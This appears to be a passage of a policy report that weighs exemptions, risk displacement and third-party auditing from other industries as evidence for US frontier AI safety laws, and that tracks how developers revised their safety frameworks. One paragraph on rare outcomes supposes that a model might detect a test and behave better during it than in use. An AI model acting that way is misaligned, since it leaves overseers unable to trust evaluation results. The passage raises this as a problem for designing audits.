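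Trebbi and colleagues estimated that firms spent an average of between 1.3% and 3.3% of their wages on compliance, depending on how broadly it was defined. The share was highest among firms with around 500 employees, where it was 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. Exemptions appear to explain the lower costs of small firms, while large firms save money by giving the work to specialists. Trebbi and colleagues found no evidence that lighter enforcement explained the lower costs of either group.

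These figures leave out the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system, which may be the main entry barrier. They also cover only existing firms, so they omit entrepreneurs who read the rules and gave up.

### Bad products or lost competition?

| Study | Firms and products | Innovation | Safety or privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues: GDPR, websites | Fewer vendors per site and more concentration, mostly temporary | Not measured | Less data sharing at first |
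| Janßen and colleagues: GDPR, apps | 47% fewer new apps; cause of exits disputed | 40–44% fewer successful new apps | New apps slightly less intrusive |
| Rogers: Class III to II | Many more new firms | Patents and new products more than doubled | No clear change |
| Rogers: Class II to I | 72% more new firms | Patents probably rose | Far fewer serious injuries |
| Garicano and colleagues; Aghion and colleagues: French threshold | Firms cluster at 49 employees | About 5% lower | Not measured |
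| Trebbi and colleagues: compliance costs | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

Researchers can't tell whether a rule removed bad products or reduced competition unless they know what the missing products would have been like. Rogers comes closest to showing this, because the products that approval costs had kept out eventually reached the market, and hospitals and manufacturers reported the injuries. The new patents were also more valuable and more often cited than the earlier ones. The strict rules for established device types had therefore kept out useful products as well as any dangerous ones.

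Janßen and colleagues can judge the missing apps only by how popular similar apps became. A popular app may still misuse its users' data, and their estimate would count preventing such an app as a loss even though it would improve privacy.

### What this means for exemptions in AI laws

The GDPR and medical device results probably overstate how much the American AI laws affect entry. These laws reserve their strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and none requires anything like a clinical trial before release. A start-up with the money to train a model using 10²⁶ operations can probably also pay for a transparency report.

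Even if small developers are exempt, a bank choosing an AI model may prefer a large developer with an audited safety framework, just as websites kept Google. A small developer might then have to produce the same documents to win the contract, although the law doesn't require them.

The incentive to stay small is probably weak for fast-growing developers. Suppose a firm earns a 20% profit on $500 million in revenue, and crossing the threshold adds a fixed cost of $5 million a year. Its profit returns to $100 million once revenue reaches $525 million, which takes less than a month if revenue doubles every year. If the duties also cost 2% of revenue, perhaps through delayed releases, revenue must reach $583 million, which takes less than three months. A French manufacturer that expects little growth can gain from staying at 49 employees for years, but few AI companies would give up a year's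 growth to avoid a cost of this size.

The computing threshold is easier to exploit. A developer planning a training run slightly above 10²⁶ operations could cut the run by 5%, lose little performance and avoid the duties altogether, whatever its revenue. A developer that needs five times the threshold to match its rivals cannot do this and stay competitive. Any clustering is therefore likely to appear just below the threshold, among developers somewhat behind the leaders.

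Exemptions also leave some developers without a safety floor, and the medical device evidence suggests that lawsuits won't make up for it. When the FDA relaxed its rules, small firms increased innovation the most but improved safety the least, because a firm with few assets can't pay large damages. Rogers proposes requiring such firms to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer with money at stake would check their safety practices. That could work for common AI accidents, but insurers would struggle to price a catastrophe that has never happened, and a policy with a payout limit would cover only part of the harm.

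## Evidence that risk moves to other places and activities

Exemptions leave some risk outside a safety floor, and displacement can add to it. Work can move to another country or to a less regulated kind of firm, and customers can switch from the regulated activity to another. Economists have measured the first two shifts in a few industries, but the best-known example of customers switching activities is based on a forecast.

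### Old car batteries

American recyclers process almost every used car battery to recover the lead. Their plants release lead into the air, which is especially dangerous for fetuses and young children. In January 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency cut the legal limit for lead in the air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, while Mexico kept its limit at 1.5.

Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (2022), studied the effects on both sides of the border. In the United States, the new limit reduced lead levels by 44% around plants where the air had been over the limit, relative to places already under it. Five of the 15 battery recyclers open in 2007 had closed by the end of 2014, and output of recycled lead was down 13%.

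Exports of used batteries to Mexico were roughly flat from 2005 to 2008, began rising within months of the new limit, and had quadrupled by the end of 2014. Value added at Mexican recycling plants grew by 243% between 2008 and 2013, compared with 62% in the previous five years. Similar Mexican metal industries grew by 78% in the earlier period and shrank slightly in the later one.

Tanaka and colleagues measured the effect on health by comparing babies whose mothers lived within two miles of a Mexican plant with those whose mothers lived two to four miles away. They focused on hospitals run by the Ministry of Health, which mainly serve poorer families, and compared mothers who gave birth in the same hospital in the same year. In these hospitals, the share of babies weighing under 2.5 kg rose by 4.8 percentage points near the plants, from 12.8%. Across hospitals of all types, it rose by 2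 points, from 9.5%. There was no clear effect among mothers in private hospitals or other public hospitals.

The increase appeared in 2009 with no upward trend before it, which makes the new American rule a likely cause. But it is much larger than the rise of 0.2 points that earlier research found among mothers living within a mile of new industrial plants in the United States. Tanaka and colleagues suggest the difference is because battery recycling is unusually dirty and these mothers were unusually vulnerable. They couldn't check lead levels in the air because nobody measured them systematically outside Mexico City.

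These results do not show whether total harm rose or fell, because the study did not measure the health gains near American plants. As a rough calculation, suppose that harm is proportional to the lead in the air around the plants, so that harm in the United States fell by 44%, and that the lost 13% of output all moved to Mexico. Total harm then rose only if recycling a tonne of lead in Mexico did more than 3.4 times as much damage as it had in the United States. That is possible but far from certain, since the two countries had the same limit on paper before 2009. However, American output had been growing before the rule, so the amount displaced may well be more than 13%, which would lower the 3.4 threshold.

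### The usual size of a pollution haven

Economists call a place whose lax rules attract dirty industry a pollution haven. Battery recycling is one of the clearest known examples, but it isn't typical. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviews two decades of research and concludes that stricter rules do increase imports of dirty goods, but that the effects tend to be small and confined to a few industries. In one study it cites, a 1% rise in American pollution-control costs was associated with a 0.4% rise in net imports from Mexico. In another, covering 42 countries, a 10% wider gap in energy prices between two trading partners raised imports by 0.2%. The evidence on where companies invest is less consistent, and results vary with the data and method.

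The main reason is probably that complying costs less than moving. American steel, paper and oil-refining plants spent about 1% of their turnover on environmental compliance in 2005, which is little compared with the price of a new steelworks abroad. Distance also matters. Differences in environmental rules between American states had no systematic effect on where manufacturers put new plants, yet within New York State, counties under strict air-quality rules received nearly 63% fewer relocating plants than other counties. A firm that moves to the next county keeps its customers and perhaps its workers, so a small saving can be enough to justify the move.

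Used batteries and refined lead are easy to ship, so recycling is one of the easier activities to relocate. Tanaka and colleagues cite an estimate that meeting the new limit would cost 14 plants a combined $9.6 million a year, or less than $10 per tonne of lead produced. Either the estimate was too low for the older plants, or a very small difference in cost was enough to move recycling elsewhere.

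Carbon emissions are a useful comparison because economists have both predicted displacement and looked for it afterwards. They measure it with the leakage rate, which is the share of an emissions cut that reappears somewhere else. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) collected 25 modelling studies and found an average predicted rate of 27%, with estimates from −8% to 90%. At a rate of 27%, a cut of 100 tonnes lowers world emissions by 73 tonnes. The rate can be negative because cleaner technology developed under an emissions rule may spread to places without one and reduce emissions there too.

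Studies of firms' behavior are mixed and often more reassuring. *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) compared French manufacturers inside the European Union's carbon market with similar firms outside it. The regulated firms cut emissions by 14% to 16% without shrinking, and they did not import more inputs or switch to more carbon-intensive ones. They bought cleaner equipment. But the data stop in 2012, when manufacturers still received most of their permits free and so had less reason to leave. Clean Energy Wire reported on another study, which found that most German companies in the scheme did not invest more outside the EU. Nicolas Koch, a co-author of that study, pointed to the high capital cost of relocating. But Chen and colleagues also found studies in which investment did move away from both the European scheme and China's pilot schemes.

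### Mortgages that left the banks

Activity can also move beyond a rule's reach within the same country, if a kind of firm that the rule doesn't cover can do the same work. After the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators made mortgage lending more expensive for banks. Shadow banks, which lend without taking deposits, avoided much of the added cost. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) report in *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks* that shadow banks' share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015.

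Online lenders were growing quickly in the same years, so the banks might have lost this business anyway. To separate the two causes, Buchak and colleagues used regional differences in four new burdens: higher capital requirements, the treatment of mortgage servicing rights (the right to collect payments on a loan), lawsuits over past mortgages, and the transfer of some lenders to a different supervisor. In each case, banks retreated most where the burden was heaviest, and shadow banks filled part of the gap. In their 2017 working paper, they used a model of the whole market to attribute roughly 60% of shadow banks' growth to regulation and 30% to technology. An earlier draft put the split at 55% and 35%, so the exact figures depend on the model.

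This is a much bigger shift than most pollution studies find. If the shadow banks' share had gone from 25% to 50%, regulation would account for 15 of those 25 points, or a fifth of the lending that banks used to do. The lending moved easily because borrowers could apply to a different company without anything physical having to move.

It is harder to say how much risk moved with the loans. In an early draft of the study, shadow banks' mortgages defaulted only a little more often than banks' did, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. On that measure, u, the harm per unit outside the floor, is barely higher than h, and the displacement adds little harm. But capital requirements exist for bad years, and default rates in a recovery are a poor guide to those. Buchak and colleagues note in their slides that the largest shadow banks had disappeared straight after the crisis. The new online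 lenders relied almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that support much of the mortgage market, according to Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'*. So some of the risk that left the banks probably ended up with taxpayers. But a lender without depositors can fail without anyone losing their savings.

Amit Seru, one of the co-authors, argued in a 2019 lecture that regulators should analyse a policy's effects on banks and shadow banks together. A supervisor who looked only at banks would have seen safer balance sheets but missed that the loans had moved to shadow banks.

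### Infants on aircraft

American airlines let a child under two fly free on a parent's lap. Safety investigators have long wanted infants in their own restraints because a lap offers little protection in a crash. The Federal Aviation Administration declined to require this in 2005, reasoning that the cost of another ticket would lead some parents to drive instead, which is more dangerous than flying with a baby on one's lap.

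Newman, Johnston and Grossman estimated in 2003 that compulsory child restraints on planes would prevent about 0.4 infant deaths a year in air crashes. The figure is so low because crashes that a child could survive only with a restraint are extremely rare. They also estimated that extra road deaths would cancel this gain if about 5% to 10% of families switched to driving. Every 1% of families who switched would therefore add between 0.04 and 0.08 road deaths a year.

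The break-even logic in the formula for AI floors also applies here, in a case where the floor has almost no risk left to remove. Nobody knows what share of families would have switched to driving, because the rule never took effect. The National Transportation Safety Board, which had recommended compulsory restraints, disputed the argument that diversion would cause deaths. The effect would also depend heavily on details such as whether airlines offered cheap infant fares and how far the family was travelling, since few people will drive from Boston to Los Angeles to save a fare.

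The argument is sound but easy to abuse, because any industry can claim that its customers will do something worse if a rule raises prices. It deserves weight when the regulated activity is already much safer than the alternative, the rule's direct benefit is small, and customers are sensitive to price. Flying with an infant probably meets all three conditions. A medical chatbot might too, if it gives better advice than the internet forum its users would otherwise consult. The argument makes little sense as an objection to testing a model for help with nerve agents, because the user's alternative is usually less capable.

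### When a strict rule spreads

Sometimes the opposite happens, and firms follow a strict rule even in places that never adopted it. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012 because the European Union often sets the rule. In Bradford's account, the effect requires a large market that firms don't want to lose, a regulator able to enforce strict rules, and customers who can't easily move out of the regulator's reach. Firms must also find it cheaper to make one version of a product than several.

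The last condition depends on whether meeting the European standard everywhere costs less than keeping a second version. Suppose the standard adds $2 to the cost of each unit, and running a separate, laxer version for the rest of the world costs $5 million a year. A firm that sells a million units a year outside Europe would spend $2 million bringing them up to the standard, so it makes one version. At ten million units, the cost would be $20 million, so the firm makes two. Rules spread most easily when their costs are mostly fixed, because a firm that already complies in one market pays little more to comply in others.

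Batikas and colleagues found that after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, even websites that served non-EU audiences and were not bound by it cut their connections to outside technology firms. The number of these firms on leading websites soon recovered, so the cuts may not have lasted.

Governments can also copy the rule. Perkins and Neumayer found in 2012 that developing countries that exported more cars and parts to places with strict emission standards tended to have stricter standards themselves. Their carmakers already had to build cleaner vehicles for export, so a strict rule at home cost them less. This is only a correlation, and richer or better-governed countries may export more cars and also regulate them more strictly.

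When the North American Free Trade Agreement opened the Mexican market to used American cars, total pollution increased because the cars that moved south stayed on the road longer, according to research that Tanaka and colleagues cite. An industry that spreads a high standard through its new products can therefore still export harm through its old ones.

### Which way a floor pushes

Moving costs explain much of the difference between these cases. Mortgage borrowers could switch lenders at almost no cost, and a lot of lending moved. Steelworks and cement plants are expensive to move, and few did. *Globalization and the Environment* (Copeland, Shapiro and Taylor, 2021) reports that about 22% of output crosses borders in the five dirtiest industries, compared with 5% in the five cleanest. Dirty industries are therefore more exposed to foreign competition, but many stay where they are because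 their heavy equipment is hard to move.

Some parts of AI are harder to move than others. A data centre is about as hard to move as a steelworks, but a trained model is a file that is easy to move, and a customer can switch to another developer's model by changing a few lines of code. Developers may therefore stay where they are while their customers leave, as happened with the banks.

It matters just as much whether companies that escape a rule can still sell to the people it protects. The American lead limit applied to the air around a plant, not to the lead itself, so a battery maker could still buy lead refined in Mexico. A car emission standard applies to every new car sold, so a carmaker gains nothing by moving its factory. The European AI Act resembles the car standard because it covers general-purpose models placed on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. To escape it, a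 developer would have to give up its European customers, which few large companies will do. The Act is harder to enforce against a supplier with no European business to lose, such as a foreign group that posts an open-weight model for anyone to download.

AI floors also have a good chance of spreading to other places when they require work that a developer does once for each model, such as testing for dangerous capabilities or securing the model's weights. A developer that has done this work for California or the EU has no reason to skip it for customers in Brazil. Rules about how a model behaves spread less readily, because a developer can easily set a chatbot to refuse a request in one country and answer it in another.

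How much displacement harms the country that made the rule depends on where the pollution does its damage. Airborne lead falls close to the plant, so people near American recycling plants breathed cleaner air whatever happened in Mexico, and a government that counted only its own citizens could call the rule a success. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory releases it, so leakage takes away part of the benefit at home too.

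Harm from AI can cross borders, as carbon emissions do, but it can also be directed at a chosen target. A model trained abroad can help someone attack a hospital in the country whose safety floor its developer avoided. Carbon leakage of 27% still leaves most of the benefit of an emissions cut, because climate damage depends on total emissions. But if one uncovered model is enough for a catastrophe, a floor that binds 90% of AI developers may remove much less than 90% of the danger.

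The carbon models suggest that covering more of the world's emissions reduces leakage more effectively than setting weaker targets. In the analysis by Chen and colleagues, predicted leakage fell by about 4.7 percentage points for every additional 10% of world emissions under the scheme, and by about 9 points when the scheme included a border tax or a subsidy to exposed producers. The strictness of the emissions target made no significant difference. One of the studies they review predicted that if China joined the EU's effort, leakage through lost competitiveness would drop from 28% to 3%. These results depend on the models' assumptions about trade, but that drop comes from adding a single large producer. Frontier AI has far fewer producers than steel or cement, so bringing in one more could matter even more.

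## Trials and field studies of inspection and auditing

Bringing more developers under a safety floor lowers risk only if the floor changes what they do. The theory of symbolic compliance dates to 1977, when John Meyer and Brian Rowan proposed that organisations adopt departments, procedures and plans partly because outsiders expect them, and then keep these formal structures separate from their daily work. A hospital, for example, might write a detailed policy that its nurses never read.

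In 1992, Lauren Edelman applied this idea to American civil rights law. She argued that symbolic compliance is likely when a law is vague about what counts as compliance, regulates procedures more than results, and is weakly enforced. Employers facing such a law created equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which helped them look compliant whether or not they treated anyone more fairly. Edelman thought these structures could still have real effects, since the people hired to run them sometimes pushed for change.

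The American AI laws have all three features to some degree. Developers choose their own precautions, the duties are mostly procedural, and fines for a first violation are capped at $1 million. A firm that complies only on paper will still have excellent documents, so researchers can't detect symbolic compliance by reading them. They have to measure separately what the firm does.

### Auditors who work for the polluter

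Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution and sent the results to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

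Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in a sample of 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in two industrial regions. About half the plants, chosen at random, spent two years under the reformed system.

The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, about $900, which was enough to cover the work. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per plant and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

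Plants under the old system reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. Near the end of the second year, the engineers repeated readings at plants in both groups.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
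| Readings within the limit when engineers repeated them | 56% | 62% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29 points | 5 points |
| Airborne particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particle readings just below the limit when repeated | 19% | 14% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement did not come simply from more honest auditors signing up for the new system.

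About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were far above it. They cleaned up because an honest audit was a serious threat only to the worst polluters. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases when its own inspectors found pollution at up to 1.5 times the limit, compared with more than 70% when they found it above ten times the limit.

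Those few plants strongly influence the average. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimated effect to 0.11 standard deviations. The extreme readings were probably genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations. Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but they left out the running costs of pollution controls and had to rely on uncertain outside estimates of pollution damage.

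The trial tested the whole package, so it can't isolate the effect of each change. Reported pollution at reformed plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. The parts also depend on one another. Without repeat readings, an auditor could collect the higher fee and keep inventing results. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. The full package didn't lead more plants to file audits. Roughly 30% filed none in a given year under either system, though some of these had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them.

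### More visits and more data

The same researchers ran a second trial at the same time, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). The trial doubled the inspection rate at some plants and required the regulator to allocate the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

The extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose where to go, it inspected half of all plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten visits. Random visits found fewer extreme violators, and the audit trial had shown that only extreme violators faced much risk of penalties. In the researchers' simulations, inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The regulator had poor information about which plants were dirty, so better measurements would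 have made its targeting even more effective.

Measurements don't help much if the regulator can't use them. *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2020) studied factories in the Gujarati city of Surat that had to install sensors in their chimneys. The regulator received readings from only some of the factories, and the study found no difference in emissions between those factories and the rest.

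The regulator had no power to punish a factory on the basis of sensor data. Each week it sent a text message to the five factories furthest over the limit. A factory that stayed on the list got a letter in the second week, a meeting in the third and an inspection in the fourth. Only a new sample from that inspection could lead to legal action. The trial was also a weak test, because factories in the comparison group had sensors too and may have cut their emissions once they could see them.

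### Random inspections in California

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency picked some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar uninspected firms. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The published confidence intervals appear to be in logarithms. Converted to percentages, they run from about 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for costs.

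The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims rather than from the logs employers must keep, because inspectors often make firms improve their logs. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large American factories more than doubled after the federal regulator fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. In a study based on the logs, better record-keeping could have looked like more accidents. Reports of AI incidents may rise for the same reason when a law starts to work.

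Inspected firms were no more likely to close. By 2006, 4.4% of them had disappeared, compared with 5.6% of the others. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) gave a confidence interval for employment from a 0.5% fall to a 5.8% rise, so a large loss of jobs is unlikely. The interval for sales is much wider and includes a fall of 8.4%. The study therefore shows no sign of displacement through closures, but inspected firms may still have lost some business to competitors.

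Levine told Congress that random selection made this the "gold standard" of evidence, but a US Department of Labor review rated the evidence only "moderate". The researchers did not have the list from which the agency drew its random sample, so they had to find comparison firms themselves, and inspectors had some freedom to skip firms on the list. Injuries had followed similar trends in the inspected and comparison firms before the inspections, which makes a real effect likely.

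The later study *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) supports the finding, using a federal programme that allocated some inspections at random. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, also a fall of 9%. Johnson, Levine and Toffel calculated that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection would help most, and nearly as many by inspecting those where it expected the most injuries.

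Random inspections thus helped in the United States but achieved little in Gujarat. One likely reason is that American employers pay for injuries through insurance and lost work, so an inspector who points out a dangerous machine is helping the owner. Levine estimated that a single inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. Waste water from a textile factory in Gujarat harms people downstream, so the factory gains nothing from cleaning it and acts only when it fears a penalty. AI developers have reason to fix errors that annoy customers, but most victims of a catastrophe would be strangers, so for catastrophic risks developers' incentives are closer to the factory's.

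### Plans that firms write for themselves

The California inspectors checked workplaces against state-written rules, whereas under the American AI laws each developer writes most of its own. This approach, called management-based regulation, has a longer history in food safety, industrial safety and pollution control. A meat processor, for example, might have to identify each point where contamination could enter its production line, plan how to prevent it, and keep records.

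Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), compared ordering firms to plan with two older approaches. A regulator can require a particular technology, which works well if firms are similar and the regulator knows what they should install. It can instead require a particular result, which works well if it can measure that result. Coglianese and Lazer argue that ordering firms to plan can be effective when firms differ a lot and results are hard to monitor, because each firm knows its own operations better than an official does.

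AI fits the conditions that favour self-written plans well, because developers build different systems, methods change quickly, and no agreed test measures how safe a model is. But a regulator that can't measure results also can't easily tell whether a plan is good or whether staff follow it. Edelman expected symbolic compliance under similar conditions.

The best evidence that required plans can change conduct comes from laws on toxic chemicals. In the 1990s, 14 American states required manufacturers to review their production processes and set goals and procedures for reducing risk, without dictating the methods or the size of the reduction. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) used data on about 31,000 plants across the country and found that plants under these laws reduced their toxic releases more than other plants did, and were more likely to take steps to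 create less toxic waste in the first place.

Planning may have worked because it saved plants money. A plant that reviews its processes may find that it is wasting expensive chemicals, which gives it a reason to stop regardless of the law. If so, the gains should come early and shrink as the easy savings run out. An AI developer's first serious review could also reveal easy improvements, such as removing access to model weights from staff who don't need it, but it is less likely to persuade the developer to delay a profitable release.

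Plants reported the releases in Bennear's data themselves. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of similar pollution prevention plans, better monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. The finding that plants also changed their processes makes it less likely that only their reporting changed, but it doesn't establish how much pollution fell. Few other studies can answer that question. Coglianese and Nash (2006) noted in *Management-Based Strategies* that little empirical work existed, despite growing interest from policymakers.

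### Designing an audit for AI developers

The Gujarat trial suggests that Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the audit's result gives too little protection if developers still choose and pay their auditors. An auditor that expects to earn $1 million a year from a client for five years risks losing $5 million in revenue by displeasing that client, even if each year's fee is fixed in advance. The pressure to please clients will be stronger in AI than in textiles because there are so few large AI developers that an auditor that loses one client may not find another.

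A state could charge developers a levy and assign auditors itself, so that developers no longer choose and pay their own auditors. Assigning auditors at random each year might work badly, because an auditor would need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for cases like this. They also note that concern for their reputation may do more to keep auditors reliable when there are only a few of them, but that American credit rating agencies did not stay reliable even though their market is very concentrated.

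Illinois auditors will check whether a developer has followed its own framework. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test each model for help with biological weapons before release. The auditor can confirm that staff ran the tests, but the developer still passes if the questions were too easy to reveal anything. An equivalent audit in Gujarat would have checked whether a factory followed its own plan for treating waste water, without sampling the water.

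Such an audit can still catch a developer that ignores its own promises, and Bennear's results suggest that planning has some value even when the law requires no particular result. But the audit also makes precise promises riskier, since an auditor can fail a developer for missing a stated deadline but not for missing a vague aspiration. Auditors could also repeat some of the developer's tests with their own questions, or try to reach the model weights without permission, which would be a smaller step than setting standards for the frameworks themselves. These checks would measure whether a precaution works, and legislators wouldn't first have to agree on how safe a model must be.

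Someone also has to check the auditor. With so few developers, a regulator that re-examined 20% of them each year would visit only one or two. It would do better to repeat a random 20% of the individual checks in every audit. An auditor who invented one result would then have a 20% chance of being caught, rising to 49% for three. If auditors who were caught lost the right to audit anyone, those odds could be enough to deter most cheating.

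But repeat checks need standard methods. In Gujarat, auditors and engineers measured the same pollutants with the same technology and procedures, so a large gap between their readings was evidence of cheating. Two honest teams testing an AI model may get different answers because they phrased their questions differently. The Illinois statute refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which AI auditors have yet to develop. The NYU Stern Center suggests that the state's emergency management agency publish guidance on what an adequate audit contains. Officials could then compare audits with that guidance, but they would still need the staff and access to repeat parts of an audit.

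Bad findings in honest reports then need to have consequences. The dirtiest factories in Gujarat reduced their pollution because the regulator was willing to cut off their electricity. A first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any developer large enough to need an audit. The published summary may have more effect than the fine if customers, investors or courts pay attention to it.

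### Outcomes that are too rare to count

Researchers could run a trial of AI audits much like the one in Gujarat, assigning some auditors at random and repeating their tests to see who reports accurately. They could also measure how often outsiders get past a model's safeguards. But they could not measure the effect on disasters as researchers have for pollution and injuries. Suppose each of ten developers has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and good audits halve it. The chance of a decade without any catastrophe is 82% without the audits and 90% with them, so a decade without one would be almost no evidence that the audits had worked.

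Test results must therefore stand in for the outcome that matters, and developers can prepare for tests. The Gujarat auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could switch on its filters or run its boiler more gently that day. A developer can train a model to do well on a familiar test, and a model that detects a test might behave better during it than in use. Unannounced tests with new questions would be harder to prepare for, but they would cover only the dangers someone had thought to test.

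## What covered AI developers have done under the new laws

California's safety floor has been in force for less than a year, so nobody can yet measure its effect on conduct as researchers did in Gujarat. But developers have published and revised their safety frameworks, a watchdog has accused one developer of breaking its own framework, and California has sued. An older law on hiring software shows how little a disclosure duty can produce.

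### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using automated hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The audit compares how often the software favours candidates of each sex and race. Employers must post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software, but the law doesn't require them to fix any gap the audit reveals.

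For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues sent 155 student investigators to look for employers' audits and notices to candidates, as a job applicant would. Of the 391 employers they checked, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only software that substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and each employer judges whether its own software does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such software, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it. An employer whose audit shows a large gap also has a reason not to publish it, since a rejected candidate could use the figures in a discrimination suit.

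The city did little to check for violations. The New York State Comptroller reported in a December 2025 review that the responsible department had received only two complaints. When state auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring software, staff misdirected three quarters of the calls. The department had found one problem among the 32 companies it checked, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

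Frontier developers are few and well known, so they can't escape notice as easily. But they too interpret their own duties, and enforcement depends on someone comparing their promises with their actions.

### How much the frameworks promise

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Most of these frameworks would probably exist without the law, so the law matters mainly if it improves them or makes developers follow them.

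Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would score 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best of all peers combined |
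|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: what the company will do about risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: how it looks for risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: how it measures risks and sets limits | 17% | 39% |

Companies could improve most quickly on governance, since other industries worked out long ago how to organise it. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Improving analysis is harder, because even the best current practices fall well short. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without defining them.

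The scores measure distance from a standard that several of the same researchers had proposed earlier, so a different group might have chosen a less demanding one. A commitment also raises a company's score whether or not it is a good one, and a company may do more than it writes down.

When a law enforces a developer's own promises, the wording of those promises matters more than the framework's score. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, so a developer that considers pausing and then continues has kept its promise. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53.

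### How the promises have changed

SB 53 lets developers weaken their frameworks if they publish a justification. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) examined how often developers have weakened their commitments and whether a reader of their explanations would notice.

Zhu collected 43 versions of the twelve companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how strongly it binds the company, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. For example, changing "will" to "may" is material, but renumbering a section isn't.

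Companies made 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them, or 75%, the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share stays between 67% and 78% when any one company is left out. Zhu counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings, but excluding them lowers the share only to 70%.

The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments, so it does not mean that frameworks became weaker overall. If all of the new commitments count as improvements, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes. These counts can't show whether the weakenings or the additions mattered more.

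Some of the weakened promises were important. OpenAI had committed to keep enabling external research and government access when it released models, but the next version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. Google DeepMind had set one danger threshold at a substantial acceleration in AI progress ("e.g. 2x") from its 2020–2024 rate. The new version dropped the number and refers only to "historical rates". Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models and disclosed the change in its change log.

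Zhu then checked whether each change appeared in the company's own account of the revision, such as a change log or blog post. Eight of the twelve pairs had such an account, and those eight pairs contained 392 material changes.

| What the company's account told readers | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That this commitment, or its class, had changed in this direction | 140 | 36% |
| The commitment or its class, but not the direction or substance | 134 | 34% |
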